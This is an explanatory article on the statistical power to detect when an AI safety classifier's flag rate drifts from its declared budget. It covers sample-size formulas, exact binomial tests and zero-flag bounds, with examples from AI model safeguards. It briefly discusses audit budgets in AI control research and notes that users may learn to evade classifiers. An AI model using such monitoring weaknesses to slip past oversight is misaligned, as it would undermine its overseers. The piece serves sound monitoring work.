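# Statistical power for detecting drift in a classifier's flag rate from its declared budget

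## What is a flag-rate budget, and what counts as drift from it?

A safety classifier is a program, usually a machine-learning model, that checks an AI system's traffic for content that may be harmful. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run these classifiers on user inputs and model outputs. A flag is the classifier's decision to block a unit of traffic, escalate it to a reviewer, or reroute it to another model. The flag rate is the share of units flagged.

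Flags cost money and try people's patience, so operators often state in advance how many they expect or will tolerate, such as 0.1% of requests. That stated rate is the declared budget, written p0. The true rate may later drift from it. A test's statistical power is the probability that it reports a deviation of a given size when one exists. At a budget as low as 0.1%, a check on a few thousand requests has very little power.

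The running example is a budget of 0.1% of requests and a true rate that has risen by 20%, to 0.12%. The relative deviation d is the true rate divided by the budget, minus one, so here d = 0.2. In absolute terms, the change is 0.02 percentage points, or 20 extra flags in every 100,000 requests.

### What the operator counts

Even a simple count of flags needs a rule for what counts as one flag. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a language model released in June 2026, lists several outcomes of the same classifier decision. In the web and mobile apps, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Through the API, the request fails and the developer receives a reason code, unless the developer has opted in to automatic rerouting. All of these outcomes are flags, but a developer's program that resends the blocked request may add a second flag where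 an app user would have produced one.

Some operators screen requests in stages. For Claude Opus 5, a later model, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes the requests it flags to a second model, which judges the input and output. An operator could set a budget for either stage. The probe's flag rate drives computing costs, while the second model's is closer to what users notice, so a stated flag rate is of little use unless readers know which stage it refers to.

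A budget can also be a target or a ceiling. With a target, the operator expects the rate to sit at p0, and a move in either direction is a deviation. With a ceiling, the operator undertakes only to stay below p0. A classifier that runs at 0.05% under a ceiling of 0.1% could almost double its flags without a breach, so anyone who wants to notice the doubling needs to know the 0.05% as well. (Operators who calibrate a score threshold to a budget often end up somewhat below it anyway, because many classifiers give scores in coarse steps.)

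### Requests and sessions

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions", and that in its early data more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the older model. The 5% figure looks like a ceiling, but it describes early data and is not a commitment. It is also measured per session, meaning a whole conversation or stretch of agent work, while the classifiers act on single requests. The announcement gives neither the length of a session nor the rate per request.

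The two rates can differ greatly. If each of the k requests in a session is flagged independently with probability q, the probability of at least one flag in the session is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The illustrative values below come from this formula.

| Requests per session | Session rate at 0.1% per request | Session rate at 0.12% per request | Per-request rate that gives 5% of sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
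| 1 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5.00% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.60% | 1.02% |
| 20 | 1.98% | 2.37% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 4.88% | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 9.52% | 11.31% | 0.05% |

So "5% of sessions" could mean one request in a hundred or one in two thousand. The session rate can also change even if the classifier stays the same. If typical sessions grow from 20 requests to 40, the session rate rises from 1.98% to 3.92% with the per-request rate still at 0.1%. The effect may be larger for agents than the number of requests suggests, because screening on Opus 5 covers files, search results and the output of connected tools, any of which can trigger a fallback.

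The independence assumption makes the formula overestimate the session rate. A user who asks one question about virology tends to ask more, so flags cluster in fewer sessions.

Organisations are a third possible unit. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the original system card on a separate safeguard, meant to make the model less effective at developing rival frontier models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company later replaced the hidden intervention with a visible fallback, which counts as a flag here. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly three in ten of their requests. An auditor who sampled requests from only one of them would find a rate about a thousand times the stated one, although both figures would be correct.

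### Which traffic the budget covers

A classifier's flag rate can vary widely with the material it screens, even when all of it is harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an earlier Anthropic system, the classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Results from outside tests of Fable 5 also varied widely. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, the evaluators behind the agent test Agents' Last Exam reported about 35%, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figure of "less than 5% of sessions", because they are rates per task on test sets, while Anthropic's is a rate per session on what its users sent.

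Whether the budget covers all traffic or only benign traffic matters more. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, let a monitor flag at most 10% of benign traces, where a trace is the record of one agent run. They chose this because a deployer can set the threshold from the monitor's scores on benign traces alone, which fixes the benign flag rate whatever the prevalence (the share of traffic that is truly harmful). They contrast it with the audit budget in research on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. There, reviewers can check only a small fraction of all trajectories, 2% in the set-up they cite. They argue that the two budgets coincide in deployment because misuse is rare and most flagged traffic is benign.

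That holds at 10% or 2%, but I​t is much shakier at 0.1%. Write f for the flag rate on benign traffic, r for the flag rate on harmful traffic and π for the prevalence. The rate on all traffic is then

(1 − π) · f + π · r.

With f = 0.1% and r = 90%, a prevalence of one harmful request in 4,500 raises the overall rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, which equals the full deviation in the standing example. With f = 10%, the same prevalence raises the overall rate by less than 0.2% in relative terms. The two versions can substitute for each other only if misuse is rare compared with the budget.

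They also differ in how an operator checks them. An operator can read the overall rate off a counter, but measuring the benign rate requires agreement on what "benign" means and a labelled audit, in which people or a trusted grader judge whether each item in a sample is truly harmful. Pramod and colleagues built records in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. They count a flag on such a record as a false positive because no harm follows, but an operator who cares about what users attempt could count it as correct. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these records on most models.

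Unless a budget specifies otherwise, the calculations here take it as a rate on all requests.

### What counts as drift

Drift means that the true flag rate has moved away from the declared budget without the operator intending it. The true rate is the long-run share of inputs that the classifier flags, and the share flagged on any one day will vary around it even when nothing has changed.

The flag rate may drift because the traffic changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a mismatch that builds up after deployment, as usage evolves and adversaries adapt while the classifier keeps the implicit policy it got in training. (The paper is about how often the verdicts are right, which is broader than how many flags there are.) Even a small change in traffic can move the rate. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary requests and 5% of chemistry requests, and chemistry makes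 up 1% of the traffic. The overall rate is 0.0995%. If the chemistry share grows to 1.4%, the overall rate rises by 20%, to 0.119%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The operator may also cause drift by changing a threshold, deploying a faulty update or switching off a setting.

An announced change doesn't count as drift, because the operator has in effect replaced the budget. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is one such announcement. But operators tend to announce changes in relative terms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions for the September 2026 release and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected roughly 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. An 85% cut from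 "less than 5%" comes to less than 0.75%, if the cut applies to every kind of flag and in the same unit, but that is only another ceiling, and outsiders can't test for drift from a rate the operator has never put a number on.

Drift matters in both directions. When the rate rises, more users lose an answer they should have had, and reviewers fall behind. A team that can handle 10,000 flags a day but receives 12,000 has a backlog of 14,000 after a week. Customers may also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

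A flag rate can fall because the classifier has broken or users have learned to evade it, as well as because misuse has declined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological-weapons assistance did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account, traces this to a configuration switch that turned off both blocking and the logging of flags. It also reports that a later scan of stored conversations, with a manual audit of 62 of them, found no misuse that gave attackers actionable help.

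If the operator had expected even one flag per million exchanges, there would have been 133 expected flags, but there were none. That shortfall is obvious without a statistical test, but only if someone has written down an expected number for that particular stream of traffic.

### Testing whether the budget holds

Subtler changes do need a test. The starting hypothesis is that the budget holds, meaning the true rate p equals p0. The analyst decides in advance which counts would be unusual under that hypothesis, and reports a deviation if one of them occurs. The false-alarm rate, alpha, is the probability of reporting a deviation when the budget holds. Power is the probability of reporting one when the true rate is some other value, which must be specified for power to be defined.

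*Sample sizes required*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, works through a factory example. About 10% of a product line is defective, and the manager wants to detect a rise to 20%, which is an increase of 10 percentage points in absolute terms and 100% in relative terms. He does not want to stop the line unless it has clearly got worse, so he chooses a one-sided test, which looks only for increases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. He accepts a 10% risk of missing the change (90% power). A sample of about 102 items is enough. A classifier with a budget of 0.1% would produce an average of about 0.1 flags in the same number of requests.

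In the standing example, suppose the analyst examines 100,000 independent requests. The expected flag count m, the sample size times the budget, is 100. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 10 either way (the square root of m), so 108 flags are no reason for alarm. If the analyst reports a deviation at 118 flags or more, the false-alarm rate is about 4%. If the true rate is 0.12%, a fifth above budget, the expected count is 120, but the actual count reaches 118 only about 58% of the time. The analyst misses the deviation the other 42% of the time.

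That test was one-sided, which suits a ceiling. A target needs a two-sided test, which splits the allowance for false alarms between high and low counts. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, the test now signals drift when the count is 121 or more, or 80 or fewer. Its power to detect the 20% rise drops to about 48%, but it also has about a 53% chance of detecting a 20% fall, which the one-sided test cannot detect.

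Relative deviation is the more useful scale for classifiers because 20% more flags means 20% more reviews, whatever the budget. It also makes low budgets hard to check. On the factory line, a shift of 0.02 percentage points would be 0.2% of the existing rate, too small for anyone to care about, but at a budget of 0.1% it is a fifth of the budgeted rate.

### When the sample is small

Many operators have plenty of data. A service with ten million requests a day and a budget of 0.1% expects 10,000 flags a day, with chance variation of about 100 if requests are independent. A 20% rise adds 2,000 flags, so one day's count is enough to detect it. The count requires no extra data collection because the classifier already processes all the traffic.

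A sample is small when m is small, even if it contains many requests. A customer group that sends 5,000 requests a month should see only five flags. An outside evaluator sees only its own prompts and may have trouble seeing the flags. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that in Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to another model appeared in a separate log event, not in the answer. Research datasets can also be small in this sense. Pramod and colleagues had 583 benign traces for one type of attack and 947 for the other, and kept 10% of each for calibration. At their budget of 10%, the full sets should yield about 58 and 95 flags, which is workable. At 0.1%, each set should yield fewer than one flag on average.

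Shadow trials, in which a classifier runs on live traffic and records verdicts that have no effect, tend to be smaller still. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports one for a monitor that checks the output of an AI agent in production. On the day its developers connected it, the monitor misfired on a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources, and they fixed the rule that day. The registered trial then ran for 26 days with no flags. Catching the error early was useful because it would have recurred daily. The 26 clean days provide much less information about the rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged something on 2% of days, independently, would still have a 59% chance of producing no flags in 26 days.

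The cost of human labelling imposes the same limit. A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly drawn requests will see one flagged request on average if the 0.1% budget holds, and 1.2 if the rate has risen by a fifth.

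## How many requests does it take to detect a given relative change?

With a budget of 0.1%, an analyst needs about 207,000 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% relative rise in the flag rate, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With a budget of 5%, about 3,900 requests are enough. If the budget holds, the larger sample should contain about 207 flags and the smaller one about 197. The number of flags needed barely depends on the budget, which follows from the standard sample-size formula.

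### Deriving the formula

Suppose the analyst examines n requests, and the classifier flags each with the same probability, independently of the rest. Stata's *power oneproportion*, the manual entry for a statistics package's sample-size command, lists these conditions among the assumptions behind the test, along with a number of observations fixed in advance. (Real traffic is clustered, which usually pushes the required number up.)

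If the budget holds, the observed flag rate scatters around p0 with a standard deviation of √(p0(1 − p0)/n). For large samples the scatter roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve, so the analyst can choose how many standard deviations above p0 to put the alarm line. Call that number zα. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so zα is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. A two-sided test allows 2.5% on each side, which makes zα 1.960. The upper alarm line is then at

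p0 + zα · √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

Now suppose the true rate has moved to p1 = p0(1 + d). The observed rate scatters around p1 instead, with a standard deviation of √(p1(1 − p1)/n). For 80% power, 80% of this scatter has to fall above the alarm line, so the line must be 0.842 standard deviations below p1. Call this second number zβ. (It is 1.282 for 90% power.) The same alarm line is therefore also at

p1 − zβ · √(p1(1 − p1)/n).

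Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [zα · √(p0(1 − p0)) + zβ · √(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p1 − p0)².

NIST gives the same formula, and San Diego State University's *Power and Sample size for Proportion Data* derives an equivalent one from the rule for rejecting the null hypothesis. For a two-sided test, the formula leaves out the chance that a raised rate triggers the lower alarm. Stata's power calculation includes that chance, but it is below one in 100,000 in the running example.

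The formula uses the budget to calculate how much the observed rate should vary when nothing has changed, which makes this a score test. A Wald test uses the observed rate instead. In Stata's example, detecting a change from 30% to 50% takes 44 observations with a score test and 50 with a Wald test. In the running example, switching to a Wald test raises the requirement from 207,000 requests to 235,000. The operator has stated the budget in advance, so there is little reason to use a test that needs more requests.

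### The running example in full

Here p0 is 0.001 and p1 is 0.0012. The calculation for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power goes as follows:

- Budget term: 1.960 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.06195
- Drift term: 0.8416 × √(0.0012 × 0.9988) = 0.02914
- Sum, divided by the difference of 0.0002: 455.4
- Squared: about 207,400 requests

If the budget holds, the expected count in 207,400 requests is 207 flags, with a standard deviation of about 14. The upper alarm line is 1.96 standard deviations higher, at about 236 flags. If the true rate is 0.12%, the expected count is 249, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the count reaches the line roughly four times in five.

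The alarm line is only about 14% above budget, even though the analyst designed the test to detect a 20% rise. An analyst who waited for an observed excess of 20% would miss a true 20% rise about half the time. Power increases gradually with the size of the drift, and the same sample has about 31% power against a 10% rise and 98% against a 30% rise.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of requests needed because it uses a smooth normal curve, while flags come in whole numbers. With 207,400 requests, an exact calculation gives an upper alarm threshold of 237 flags and power of about 78%. NIST gives a correction recommended by the statisticians Fleiss, Levin and Paik, which adds 1/(p1 − p0) to the sample size. In NIST's factory example, it raises the requirement from 102 items to 112. Here it adds 5,000 requests, for a total of about 212,400, and brings the exact power back to about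 80%.

In flags, the correction comes to 1/d whatever the budget. That is 10 extra flags on top of about 800 when the analyst is looking for a 10% change, and one extra on top of about 10 when looking for a doubling. (With fewer expected flags than that, the analyst should drop the formula and use exact tests.)

A service that handles ten million requests a day collects 207,000 in half an hour, although half an hour of traffic may not resemble the rest of the day. A customer group that sends 5,000 requests a month would need about three and a half years, and the operator would probably have replaced the classifier several times by then.

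### Counting flags instead of requests

When flags are rare, 1 − p0 and 1 − p1 are both so close to 1 that they can be dropped from the formula. Writing p1 as p0(1 + d) then leaves

n = (zα + zβ · √(1 + d))² / (p0 · d²).

Multiplying both sides by p0 gives the expected flag count:

m = (zα + zβ · √(1 + d))² / d².

The budget does not appear on the right-hand side, so once the analyst has chosen a false-alarm rate and a power, the expected flag count depends only on the relative change. For a 20% rise, it is 8.305/0.04, or about 208 flags. The number of requests is m/p0, so halving the budget doubles the number of requests needed to detect the same relative change.

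Epidemiologists have used the same result for decades. *Design Considerations*, a chapter by Breslow and Day for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, covers studies that compare the deaths in a group with the number expected from national or local rates. For a given expected number and false-alarm rate, power depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the expected one. In the chapter's example, a study expects 20 deaths, and 29 or more are a significant excess at the 5% level. If the true rate is 1.5 times the expected one, the study has 60% power to detect the increase. An audit that expects 20 flags has the same power to detect a 50% rise, whether it draws 20,000 requests under a 0.1% budget or 40,000 under a 0.05% budget.

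The table below gives the number of requests needed for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. The figures come from the full formula without the correction for whole numbers, except for the last row, which uses the rare-flag version.

| Budget | 10% rise | 20% rise | 50% rise | 100% rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 15,300 | 3,930 | 674 | 185 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 20,500 | 3,540 | 979 |
| 0.1% | 807,000 | 207,000 | 35,700 | 9,910 |
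| 0.05% | 1,615,000 | 415,000 | 71,500 | 19,800 |
| Expected flags, rare-flag formula | 808 | 208 | 36 | 10 |

The rare-flag formula is accurate enough for planning at almost any flag-rate budget. At a budget of 0.1%, it gives 808,000 requests to detect a 10% relative rise, while the full formula gives 807,000. At a budget of 5%, it overstates the requirement by about 5–7%.

The number of requests needed grows roughly with 1/d². Detecting a 10% rise instead of a 20% rise takes 3.9 times as much traffic. The ratio is slightly below four because flag counts vary more when the flag rate is higher, which the term √(1 + d) accounts for. For quick estimates with these settings, m is about 8/d². This gives 200 flags for a 20% rise (the table has 208) and 8 for a doubling (the table has 10).

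The same inverse-square law appears in other AI evaluations. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies tests in which people choose the better of two models' answers, so equally good models should each win half the time. Its rule for 90% power is that n is about 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the true win rate from one half. Showing that a model with a 56% win rate is better, a relative change of 12%, therefore takes about 731 judgments. Detecting a 12% rise over a flag-rate budget of 0.1% with the same power takes about 763,000 requests. Both figures follow from the same formula, and nearly all of the difference comes from the baseline rate being 0.1% instead of 50%.

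Two stages of a single system can differ just as much. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes a lightweight first stage that passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. During a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If an operator adopted those two rates as budgets, detecting a 20% rise would take about 3,600 requests for escalations and about 415,000 for refusals. The operator may therefore detect a shift in traffic at the first stage long before they could confirm it at the second. But the two rates don't have to move together, so a steady escalation rate doesn't show that the refusal rate is steady.

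The same paper reports production refusal rates of 0.038% and 0.036% for two of its other designs, a relative difference of about 6%. If 0.036% were a declared budget, an analyst would need about 7.2 million requests to detect a true rate of 0.038%.

### Choosing the test

The analyst has to pick the size of change, the false-alarm rate and the power before the formula gives a number. For the running example, the choice of false-alarm rate and power changes the answer as follows:

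| Test | 80% power | 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided, 5% false alarms | 165,000 | 232,000 |
| Two-sided, 5% false alarms | 207,000 | 283,000 |
| Two-sided, 1% false alarms | 306,000 | 396,000 |

Raising power from 80% to 90% in the two-sided 5% test requires about 36% more traffic and cuts the chance of missing the drift from 20% to 10%. That is well worth it for an operator with plenty of traffic, but may not be for an outside evaluator who pays for each request.

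A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer requests than a two-sided test. If the budget is a ceiling, it is a reasonable choice as long as the operator has some other way to notice if the classifier stops flagging. An analyst shouldn't switch to a one-sided test after seeing which way the count has moved, because that doubles the real false-alarm rate.

A fall in the flag rate is slightly easier to detect than a rise of the same relative size, because a lower rate produces less random variation. A two-sided 5% test needs about 184,000 requests for 80% power to detect a drop from 0.1% to 0.08%. A sample large enough to detect the 20% rise is therefore also large enough to detect the 20% fall.

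The required sample depends more on d, the size of the change, than on these choices. Moving from the least to the most demanding test in the table multiplies the sample by 2.4, while looking for a 10% rise instead of a 20% rise multiplies it by almost four. IARC says the usual practice is to choose the smallest ratio that should not go undetected, but acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For a flag rate, the operator can base the choice on a practical consequence, such as a review backlog. If the review team has room for 15% more flags than the budget implies, a test designed to detect a 50% rise will often miss the smaller rise at which a backlog starts to form.

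### What a fixed sample can detect

Often the sample size is already fixed, by a customer's traffic or the money available for an audit. The useful calculation then runs the other way. The analyst asks for the minimum detectable ratio, the smallest ratio of true rate to budget that the sample would detect with the stated power. Stata's command finds the corresponding rate by iteration, but for rare flags there is a direct solution. Write R for the ratio, so that R = 1 + d. The formula for m then becomes a quadratic equation in √R, and for a rise its solution is

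√R = ½ · [zβ/√m + √(zβ²/m + 4 + 4zα/√m)].

For 100,000 requests under a 0.1% budget, the expected number of flags, m, is 100. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, √R is 1.137, so R, the ratio of the detectable rate to the budget, is 1.29. The smallest rise the sample can reliably detect is therefore to 0.129%, so its power to detect a rise to 0.12% is poor.

IARC offers a simpler version, based on the fact that the square root of a count has nearly the same scatter whatever the expected count. Rearranged, it gives

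R = (1 + (zα + zβ)/(2√m))²,

which comes to 1.30 for the same sample. The chapter also tabulates exact ratios for one-sided tests. The next table sets its values for 80% power beside those from the quadratic solution, all at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Expected flags | Requests at 0.1% | Two-sided, formula | One-sided, formula | One-sided, exact (IARC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2.47 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
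| 10 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 1.68 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

The formula makes the sample look a little more sensitive than it is, and the error is largest when few flags are expected.

An operator can also use these ratios to judge a sample already collected. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai traffic, or about 19 conversations. Suppose an operator adopted 0.38% as a budget and later checked it on a fresh sample of the same size. With 19 expected flags, the minimum detectable ratio for a two-sided test is about 1.7, so the check would reliably detect a rise only if the rate had reached about 0.65%. With a 0.1% budget, a sample of that size would reliably detect a rise only if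 the rate had more than doubled.

At the other extreme, the service with ten million requests a day can detect a ratio of about 1.03 from a single day's count, if requests are independent. A real change of 3% may still be too small to act on, so at that scale the operator also needs to decide how large a deviation warrants a response.

### Why absolute differences give the opposite impression

Low flag rates appear easy to check when drift is measured in percentage points. The table below keeps the absolute change at 0.02 percentage points, as in the running example, and varies the budget. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, with 80% power.

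| Budget | Rate after the change | Relative change | Requests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.02% | 0.4% | 9.3 million |
| 1% | 1.02% | 2% | 2.0 million |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 20% | 207,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.07% | 40% | 109,000 |

When the change to be detected is a fixed absolute gap of 0.02 percentage points, the lowest budget needs the smallest sample. The variance of each observation is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as flags become rare, so the same gap is easier to detect at a low rate. However, that gap is a relative increase of only 0.4% at a budget of 5%, or one extra flag for every 250 expected, compared with 40% at a budget of 0.05%, or two extra flags for every five expected.

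A margin of error in percentage points can mislead in the same way. By the usual formula, about 3,800 requests are enough to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But that margin covers every rate from zero to twice the budget. The expected number of flags in that sample is fewer than four, while detecting a 20% rise takes about 208 flags.

Cohen's h, a common measure of the distance between two proportions, causes a subtler problem. It is the difference between two transformed rates:

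h = 2 · arcsin(√p1) − 2 · arcsin(√p0).

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but advised researchers to use values from their own field where they could. A relative rise of 20% gives an h of about 0.2 when the rate goes from 50% to 60%, but only about 0.006 in the running example. Even a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% gives only 0.026. The flag rate would have to rise from a budget of 0.1% to about 1.7%, seventeen times the budget, to reach a "small" effect.

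Cohen's h works well enough for planning if the analyst calculates it from the actual rates. The sample size is then (zα + zβ)²/h², which comes to about 215,000 requests for the running example, within 4% of the main formula. For rare flags, this is the same square-root approximation that IARC uses. The sample can be far too small if the analyst instead asks software to detect a "small" effect, which sets h to 0.2. A two-sided 5% test with 80% power then needs only about 200 requests, and the expected number of flags in that sample under a 0.1% budget is 0.2.

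## What can be checked when only a few flags are expected?

The sample-size formula relies on the normal curve, which works for a sample with hundreds of expected flags but not for one with five. For small counts, the analyst has to calculate the probability of each count directly. Even then, a handful of expected flags is enough to detect only a large rise. With fewer than about three expected flags, the analyst can't detect a fall, even if the classifier has stopped working.

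### Why the normal curve fails

The normal approximation is inaccurate when only a few flags are expected, because flag counts are whole numbers and can't go below zero. Under a 0.1% budget, 2,000 requests should produce two flags on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. For a two-sided 5% test, the approximation puts the alarm thresholds at −0.8 and 4.8 flags. No count can fall below the lower threshold, so the test can't detect a flag rate below budget. An analyst would report a deviation at five or more flags, expecting a false alarm 2.5% of the time when the budget holds, but the actual rate is 5.3%. With 1,000 requests, the upper threshold is just under three flags, and a classifier that meets its budget produces three or more 8% of the time.

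The standard 95% confidence interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, improves unevenly as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) examined this interval in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. Its coverage, the share of samples for which the interval contains the true rate, should be 95%. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 observations and drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592, the interval around a single positive result ends just below 0.5%, so it no longer contains the true rate. Intervals from samples with no positives already missed the true rate because they have zero width. Coverage is back to 94.8% at 953 observations and falls to 85.2% at 954.

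Many textbooks allow the normal approximation once the expected count reaches 5, and stricter ones require 10. Brown and colleagues show that even in very large samples, coverage can be as low as 87.5% with a threshold of 5 and 92.6% with a threshold of 10.

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) similarly find that the usual error bars for language model evaluations are far too small on small benchmarks, but consider them appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. Thousands of examples aren't enough for low flag rates, because 5,000 requests under a 0.1% budget contain only about five flags.

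### The exact test

If the budget holds and requests are independent, the probability of exactly k flags in n requests is

P(k) = C(n, k) · p0^k · (1 − p0)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. To test for a rise, the analyst adds up these probabilities from the highest counts downwards and finds the smallest count c for which "c flags or more" has a probability no greater than the chosen false-alarm rate. This is the exact binomial test. When flags are rare, a simpler formula named after the mathematician Poisson gives almost the same answers:

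P(k) ≈ e^(−m) · m^k / k!

The Poisson formula depends only on the expected flag count m, so one calculation covers every combination of budget and sample size with the same m. For 5,000 requests and a 0.1% budget, the probability of no flags is 0.672% by the binomial formula and 0.674% by the Poisson.

The customer group that sends 5,000 requests a month is expected to produce five flags. At that rate, the probability of ten or more flags is 3.2%, and the probability of eleven or more is 1.4%. With 2.5% allowed on each side, the upper alarm threshold is therefore eleven. On the lower side, only a count of zero triggers an alarm, because the probability of zero or one is 4.0%. The total false-alarm rate is about 2%, well under the 5% the analyst was willing to accept. If the true rate doubles, the test has only a 42% chance of detecting the change.

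### Why more data can mean less power

The alarm threshold must be a whole number of flags, so power doesn't rise smoothly with sample size. The next table is for a one-sided 5% test of a 0.1% budget.

| Requests | Flags needed for an alarm | Actual false-alarm rate | Power against a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,100 | 9 | 2.4% | 44% |
| 4,600 | 9 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 4,800 | 10 | 2.5% | 49% |
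| 5,400 | 10 | 4.9% | 64% |
| 5,500 | 11 | 2.5% | 54% |

Between 4,600 and 4,800 requests, the threshold rises from nine flags to ten, and power falls by eight percentage points despite the larger sample. Power then climbs until the next rise in the threshold, when it drops again. Power to detect a doubling of the flag rate first reaches 80% at about 9,100 requests, but it soon drops below that and stays above 80% only from about 10,200 requests.

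*The Sawtooth Power Function in Proportion Analyses*, a worked example in the manual for the SAS statistics package, shows the same pattern at a much higher base rate. An airline wants to show that a new schedule has cut late arrivals from 30% to 20%. The normal approximation gives 119 flights for 80% power. The exact test has 80.4% power at 119 flights, but this falls to 76.2% at 122 and stays above 80% only from 130 onward. Because the airline is testing for a fall, power jumps up and then declines gradually as flights are added, the reverse of the pattern when testing for a rise.

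SAS points out that the peaks come at the same sample sizes whatever the true rate is, because they depend only on where the threshold moves. An analyst can therefore stop at 4,600 requests instead of 4,800 without knowing how large the drift might be. But the analyst has to fix that number in advance, because choosing a stopping point after seeing the count would invalidate the false-alarm rate.

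### Two intervals for the same count

Suppose the customer group has ten flags in its 5,000 requests, an observed rate of 0.2%. A confidence interval gives the true rates that are compatible with that count. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that the exact test would not reject at the 2.5% level on either side. The Wilson interval is built the same way from the normal-curve score test in the previous section.

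| 95% interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Contains the 0.1% budget? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.096% | 0.37% | Yes |
| Wilson | 0.109% | 0.37% | No |
| Standard | 0.076% | 0.32% | Yes |

The first two intervals are nearly identical, but they lead to opposite decisions about the budget. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and include Wilson among the intervals they recommend. This example supports them. With five expected flags, an analyst using Wilson reports a deviation at zero flags or at ten or more. The false-alarm rate is 3.9%, within the 5% allowance, and power against a doubling is 54%, compared with 42% for Clopper-Pearson. The exact method also needs more data, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives general formulas for how much more.

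The Wilson interval becomes unreliable when the expected count is smaller still. It is least reliable at about 0.18 expected flags, or 176 requests under a 0.1% budget. At that point a single flag makes the interval exclude the budget, and a classifier that is on budget produces at least one flag 16% of the time. With fewer than about five expected flags, Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice whenever an alarm has consequences, such as a rollback or a complaint to the operator.

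### When zero flags means nothing

A sample with no flags at all is a special case that needs no software. If the true rate is p, the probability of no flags in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with such a sample, at the one-sided 5% level, is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

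p ≈ 3/n.

When no flags appear in n requests or days, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 5,000 requests without a flag, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.06%. For the shadow trial that ran for 26 days without a flag, the upper limit on the share of days with a flag is about 11%. For 97.5% confidence, the 3 becomes 3.7.

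The same equation shows when zero flags count as evidence against a budget p0. At the 5% level, n · p0 must be at least about 3. For a budget of 0.1%, that takes 2,995 requests, or 3,688 at the 2.5% level. In a smaller sample, a test for a fall in the flag rate can never raise an alarm, even if the classifier flags nothing, because zero is the lowest possible count and is not unusual enough to reject the budget.

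The table below shows how quickly this blind spot shrinks as the sample grows, for a one-sided 5% test of whether the flag rate has fallen below its 0.1% budget.

| Requests | Expected flags | Counts that trigger an alarm | Power: rate halved | Power: rate down 90% | Power: dead classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 2 | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 | 22% | 74% | 100% |
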